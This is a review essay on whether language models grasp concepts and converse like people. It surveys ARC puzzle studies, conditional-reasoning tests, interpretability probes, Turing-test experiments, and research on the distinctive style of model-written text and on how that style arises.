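Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Other tests show the same weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that in an early round of testing, no model correctly answered any of 61.8% of the counting questions. But somebody who miscounts the mugs in a photograph still knows what a mug is, so these failures are poor evidence about concepts. The errors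 on text are more relevant, and they are a small share of the total.

### Lawns and pizza

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied sentences whose meaning depends on why someone would say them. In one item, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", but nobody mowed the lawn. The researchers asked whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. In another, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", but John is not hungry. Here they asked whether, based on what Mary said, there is pizza in the oven.

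In classical logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. By this definition, neither sentence settles the question, since Paul might have earned €50 by cooking dinner. In conversation, people usually take the first sentence to mean that Paul gets the money *only* if he mows the lawn. They don't take the second to mean that there is pizza in the oven only if John is hungry.

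| Reading of "if" | Did Paul get the €50? | Is there pizza in the oven? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Unknown | Unknown |
| "If and only if" | No | No |
| Expected human reading | No (about 88% of answers) | Yes (57% of answers) |

The researchers tested 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, answered according to classical logic. Eight others treated both kinds of sentence as "if and only if". Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer to 97% of questions like the one about the lawn but only 17% of those like the one about pizza.

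The models do differ from people here, but this isn't the failure that the prediction describes. A model that applies one rule to every "if" is more consistent than people are, and the models' average accuracy hardly varied between languages. Their answers failed to take into account why Mary would mention John's hunger. The scoring also counts a cautious answer about Paul's money as an error, although it is logically correct. Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a bias towards literal readings, which they trace to a lack of grounding, but their experiment does not test that explanation. They collected the models' answers in October and November 2025, so newer systems may do better.

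Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, looked for another kind of stability. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, gave models excerpts from a researcher's earlier work, and asked them to approach a problem from that person's newest topic the way the researcher would. A separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen-3 scored 3.51 on starting from the researcher's usual premises, both without excerpts and with excerpts from the earlier work. It scored 4.07 with excerpts from the researcher's other papers on the new topic.

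The model apparently gained more from relevant content than from examples of how the person thinks. This is weak evidence about understanding, because a colleague who had read all of someone's papers on translation might also struggle to guess how that person would approach computer vision.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also get an answer right by using an unintended rule. Researchers have studied this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

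*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) concluded from performance on ConceptARC that GPT-4 lacked humanlike abstraction. The scores of a newer model, OpenAI's o3, did not support the same conclusion. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), o3 solved about 76% of 480 ConceptARC tasks when it received the grids as numbers, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%.

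Beger, Melanie Mitchell and their colleagues also asked each model to state its rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer using a similarly roundabout rule. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

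The comparison with people is incomplete. The researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers. People might also look for patterns in the numbers if they saw tables of numbers instead of pictures, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They argue that a high score did not show that the models had used the concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

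Low scores could also understate what the models understood. When o3 received the grids as images, it produced the correct grid for only 29% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini's figures were 6% and 24%. In many cases the models had found the rule but failed to apply it, often because they misjudged the size of the grid.

A person who understands a rule can do more than apply it to one new case. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Melanie Mitchell, 2026) therefore tested models on each ARC rule in five ways. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but these three models and two weaker ones each passed all five tests on only 21% to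 58% of puzzles. The models also often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. The researchers compare this to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it.

As with *Humanity's First Exam*, some of the drop is arithmetic. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. The models also started each test in a new conversation and had to work out the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of them in both. So the five tests measure whether a model reliably finds the rule as well as whether it can use it. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. These puzzles were probably harder, and the researchers give no figure for people on the five tests.

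### Open mathematical problems and unfamiliar games

The clearest evidence that models can succeed on more than familiar wording comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Kelly and colleagues begin their paper with computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

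No training text contained these proofs, and a proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so a cue like the word "not" can't make it accept a bad argument. Whatever correlations these systems rely on are good enough to support long chains of new reasoning.

But a system needs to find a mathematical proof only once. It can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, provided it can recognise a valid proof. Someone who asks a model to read a street sign usually gets one answer and has no way to check it. A system can therefore prove a famous theorem and still get easy questions wrong now and then, which is why Kelly and colleagues measure reliability separately from peak ability.

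Models also made striking progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve every game, but the best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the perfect score.

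| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models available | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted set-up preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows long, but adds no information about the games. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July with similar settings, so part of what had looked like an inability to learn came from losing earlier reasoning between moves.

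GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on the state of each game and the rules it had inferred, and used them to plan. On the scale that Melanie Mitchell borrowed from Jacob Andreas, such notes are closer to a simulator than to a look-up table, though each simulates a very small world. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the system builds symbolic models of this kind. He asks how robust the ability is, and expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world.

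These results refute the strong claim that language models cannot form a usable model of an unfamiliar situation. They do not show how often language models do so when nothing forces them to, as when a wrong answer about pizza has no immediate consequences. In a game, by contrast, a player soon discovers a misunderstanding.

### What researchers find inside the network

A model's notes don't show how it arrives at an answer. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked inside networks as they processed puzzles. The researchers generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best language model they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

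The model's successes were not spread evenly across tasks. It solved 63% of all the grids, and if it had had an independent 63% chance on each one, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the tasks (0.63¹⁰). So it seems to have had a dependable rule for some tasks and a partial one or none for others.

The researchers then recorded the network's internal state just after it had processed the three examples. They tested whether two tasks that called for the same action, such as recolouring or removing objects, had more similar states than two tasks that called for different actions. This was true in 62% of comparisons in the first layer and 73% in a later one, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike. Simple visual features gave 60%.

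So the network represents something about what a puzzle requires, beyond how it looks. But it grouped puzzles less clearly by the concepts ConceptARC's designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues also stress that their evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the model *uses* these representations. Researchers could test this by shifting the network's state from "recolour" towards "remove" and checking whether the model starts removing objects.

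### Whether people would pass

People are not perfectly consistent either. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time in one collection, while eight of nine models did so every time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday problems, such as working out where Chicago is relative to Ali if he faces it and then turns right. When 70 participants retried the problems they had got wrong, their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first.

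People make some mistakes even on simple visual tasks. The three people in *An Exam for Active Observers* scored between 94% and 98%. A person who scored 96% and made mistakes at random would get four questions in a row right about 85% of the time, roughly what the leading models managed on *Humanity's First Exam*. The two exams are different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that understanding shouldn't require a perfect record.

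In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the same materials that people received in 258 psychology experiments, on matters such as who is to blame for an accident or what caused an event. They measured how closely the models' average answers followed people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best model reached 0.59 on text, whereas two halves of the human participants matched each other at 0.93. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly on this measure than on mathematics and coding.

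Models' reasoning has therefore improved much faster than their judgments have come to resemble people's. This could mean that machines have a different mode of understanding, as Mitchell and Krakauer suggest they might, or simply that they lack understanding in some areas. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether an unhumanlike rule holds up in new cases, and Gemini's sorting rule did not hold up.

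### Telling a concept from a store of correlations

Researchers can create new cases on which rival rules give different answers. In the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, they could place a very large object at the top. The intended rule removes it, while Gemini's rule keeps it because of its size. A shortcut that gives the right result on half of all new grids would pass ten tests in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Memorised answers would not help, because a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms.

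Several other precautions follow from the experiments. Questions about concepts should not depend on how well a model interprets images, so a model that fails with a picture should also get a text description. It should be able to keep its notes, as in the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3. People should take the same test in the same format, and their cautious answers should be scored the same way.

The strongest test would alter a model's internal representation of a rule and check whether its different uses of the rule change together. Suppose researchers found a representation of "remove the top object" and altered it to mean "remove the bottom object". If the model had a single concept behind its answers, the program it writes, the new examples it gives and its repairs of faulty examples should all follow the new rule. If only one of them changed, the model would probably be relying on separate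 associations for each task.

Even a system that passed might not have learned the way people do. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on grids alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the tasks when given three examples of each puzzle, and in 58% when given 24, more than any language model in the study. With enough examples, then, a network that has never processed a sentence can learn a fairly reliable rule. People often need only two or three examples, so a test for humanlike concepts has to limit the examples as well as vary the questions.

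## Whether models write and converse as people do

Most people use a language model by reading what it writes and replying, so they judge its likeness to a person by its language. How close that likeness seems depends on who makes the comparison and how. People who chat with a model for a few minutes often take it for a person, while a program that counts grammatical constructions can usually distinguish its prose from human writing.

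### Passing as a person

In the Turing test as Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). The judge saw the two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, and both the person and the machine tried to seem human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

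Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and details of the study. Others also received a persona, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | 5 minutes, no persona | 5 minutes, persona | 15 minutes, persona |
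|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – | – |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | 23% | – | 17% |

Judges who could not tell a model from a person would pick the model as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 had a persona, they picked it over a real person in nearly three out of four games. Judges in the 15-minute games saw almost three times as many messages as in the shorter games, but still did no better than chance at telling GPT-5 or Llama from a person.

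A machine can seem more human than a person does because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some judges decided ELIZA was human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges tested their partners' knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and most often explained their verdicts by style, such as a typing error. Passing a Turing test is therefore good evidence that a model can imitate casual chat, but weak evidence that it has the abilities that puzzles and proofs test.

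Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer experiment by Segersven and Henttonen (2026), reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, casts doubt on the second claim. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own persona for a test in Finnish. Its instructions recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and light sarcasm, and warned against lists and constant friendly validation. The researchers added only a target length, matched to the human's reply. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but the model evidently could describe humanlike chat when asked.

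Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language and appears less often in public text. Judges likewise took colloquial language as a sign of a human author on 23 occasions, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times.

Questions about experience have had mixed success in telling models from people. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model used climbing slang fluently but was unconvincing about fear and training discipline, as enactive theorists might expect. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because people have written so much about experiences such as love and feeling the wind on their faces.

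Friends might be harder to fool than strangers. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used ten years of one researcher's messages to imitate that person. The judges were friends and colleagues, who discussed a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions. They chose the system over a friend doing the same impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether friends can tell the system from the real person.

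### Sentences that are hard to read

An assistant that nobody has asked to impersonate a person writes differently. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty in reading. An invented sentence can show most of them:

"The card payment dispute queue ate the refund the clinic promised you, so calendar a call."

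A plainer version would be:

"The refund the clinic promised you is late because it is waiting with other disputed card payments, so it may help to set a calendar reminder to call."

The first version has 16 words and the second has 27. The phrase "card payment dispute queue" stacks four nouns, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. "Ate" normally takes a living subject, and "calendar" is a noun used as a verb. "The refund the clinic promised you" contains a reduced object relative clause, meaning that the noun it describes ("refund") is the object of its verb ("promised") and "that" is left out. Word pairs such as "queue ate" are rare in human writing, which makes them hard to predict. The researchers also measured the distance between words that depend on each other, such as a verb and its subject, and corrected for sentence length.

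Researchers collected text from nine leading or near-leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from five smaller open ones. All 14 models held casual conversations with a simulated user and wrote essays on school assignments. The nine larger ones also fixed bugs in real programs and discussed the changes. The researchers compared this text with film and television subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

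All nine larger models used more rare word sequences than people did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally take living ones. In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more reduced object relatives than people did. But the human baseline for conversation is subtitles, which record scripted dialogue and only roughly match conversations such as giving advice about getting a dog. The counts of rare sequences, inanimate subjects and verbs made from nouns have a human baseline only for essays. School students wrote those essays, and the models were not asked to write like them.

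Clark and colleagues therefore also compared each sentence with the version a program produced by translating it into Japanese and back. Translation changes the wording but keeps most of the content, so if it makes a construction rarer, the model could have expressed the same content without that construction. Rare sequences became less common in all three settings for almost all the larger models. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and reduced object relatives. Object relatives that kept "that" became more common, so the models seem to prefer leaving out optional words.

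The translator alone can't account for the results. A translation program favours common wording, so it might strip unusual phrases from anybody's writing, but the round trip had much less effect on text from the small Llama models and from two versions of Olmo, another open model.

The effects were smaller in essays. Dependencies were no shorter after translation, and the use of stacked nouns changed clearly for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges encourage compression, whereas each essay answered a single request. Comparing a model's first reply with its twelfth would test this.

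The style can also change considerably between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features. The study shows that the models' text contains more of what has slowed readers elsewhere, but not how much the text slows them, because it did not time anyone reading it.

### Grammar and vocabulary

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues gave six older models the first 500 words or so of thousands of texts, including news, fiction, blogs and academic articles. Models trained to follow instructions were told to continue in the same style, but they used clauses built on present participles ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction", at one and a half to two times. Versions of GPT-4o used "tapestry" and "camaraderie"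 more than 100 times as often as people. A program given only counts of 66 such features misclassified about 4% of the models' texts as human.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven open models on conversation, academic prose, instructions, stories and news. All seven deviated from human writing in every setting, and larger models were not consistently closer to it. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) reports that model-written texts contain more participles and more of these derived nouns than either student reports or expert writing.

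Models also vary their wording less than people do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared collections of model and human writing, and found the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the human text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a smaller share of distinct words in peer reviews by 12 models than in human reviews. However, the models' reviews were also longer, and any writer repeats more words in a longer text.

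This does not necessarily conflict with Clark and colleagues' finding that models use more rare word sequences, because a model can keep repeating phrases that people hardly ever use. During one coding session, Claude Opus 5 described tests as "verified red" four times.

Some of this style passes into people's own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. An analysis of more than 880,000 texts, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that writing with models makes people's styles more alike without changing the overall meaning.

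If this continues, later studies will have trouble finding an independent human baseline. Nieth and colleagues therefore used only human texts from before ChatGPT's release. People may also react against the models' style. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Emily Bender suggests that people may invent metaphors and slang to set their language apart from a machine's.

### Where the style comes from

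A system trained only to predict human text should end up writing much as people do, at least in its choice of constructions. Consistent with this, Reinhart and colleagues found that pretrained-only versions of Llama 3 used most features at nearly human rates, while instruction-tuned versions of the same models departed from those rates. Clark and colleagues saw a similar progression in Olmo, where the effects of translation grew from the pretrained version to the instruction-tuned one, and again in the version trained to reason.

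These comparisons are more informative than comparisons between different companies' models, because the versions share their pretraining. They are imperfect because the pretrained versions continued a text while the others responded to a request. Still, they make later training the most likely source of much of the style.

Different parts of that training may have conflicting effects. Human raters have tended to favour longer answers, so Clark and colleagues doubt that ratings explain the compression. They suspect the cause is training on tasks with checkable answers, which does not reward a model for being easy to follow. If training also discourages long outputs, it may favour wording that saves tokens.

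They tested whether such a cost could have this effect by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. A program checked each sentence, and the model's reward fell with length:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

Correctness is 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty for each token. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" are both correct, but the first saves a token. In some runs, a second penalty, with strength β, discouraged the model from drifting away from its original word probabilities. In theory, the best strategy then changes the odds of the shorter wording as follows:

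new odds = old odds × e^(λ × tokens saved / β)

With a small per-token penalty of λ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by e^2.5, or about 12. A model that had left out "that" half the time would now omit it about 92% of the time.

In the runs without the second penalty, every length penalty led the model to omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the two optional-"that" constructions it had trained on. Without a length penalty, its preference varied widely from run to run. The model also came to omit "that" in phrases such as "sure (that)", which had not appeared in training. Unrelated choices changed much less. Of the four that the researchers tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the second penalty.

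The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this kind of compression, but not that one caused the style of the leading models. Their developers have not published enough detail about training to check. A length penalty also explains missing words better than it explains the use of words like "tapestry".

Changing the prompt seems to help less than changing the training. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompting reduced some of the differences only marginally. In the Turing tests, however, prompting a model to adopt a persona made a large difference. These results are compatible because a judge in a short chat notices slang and tone, but not how often participles occur.

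### Checking understanding and sharing names

Training after pretraining has made models converse more like people. Lupyan calls models with only pretraining "lousy conversationalists" despite all they have learned about language and the world. But people in conversation do more than take turns and answer questions. They also build up common ground, a shared understanding of what they are talking about and what each of them knows.

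People maintain common ground in conversation partly through what researchers call grounding acts, such as asking what the speaker meant, confirming that they have understood, or asking a follow-up question. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, compared how people and models use these acts when responding as an expert listener, such as a teacher. It includes examples in which the human expert performs one of these acts and GPT-3.5 does not. Because the examples were selected, they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

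Common ground also lets people say less. Psychologists study this with the repeated reference game, in which one player describes an abstract figure and the other has to pick it out from a set. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) gives the example "lady facing right, diamond head". After a few rounds, a pair might call it "diamond lady", a name that would puzzle a newcomer. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs became more accurate as figures came up again, and the conventions they formed also helped them with new figures.

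*Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes how people working together propose a name for something, refine it and usually shorten it. Language models have not done this reliably by themselves, and the paper cites a 2024 study by Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi in which models struggled to do so. A model can still win a collaborative game by giving a full description every time, so *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025) argues for measuring how the partners' language changes as well as whether they succeed.

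Training can narrow this gap. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that further training on material from human conversations made models significantly better at forming shared names, even though they still had no body and nothing to lose from being misunderstood. The training did not include the reference game itself, so the improvement carried over to a new task.

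*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) attributes conventions to two pressures acting together, the need to succeed and the effort of communicating. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a program, not a listener, checked the grammar and content, so the model was not penalized for leaving out a word that a reader might have wanted. In a reference game, by contrast, a description that is too short makes the listener choose the wrong picture. However, the listener in the simulated games was also a model, and a name that works between two models may still confuse a person.
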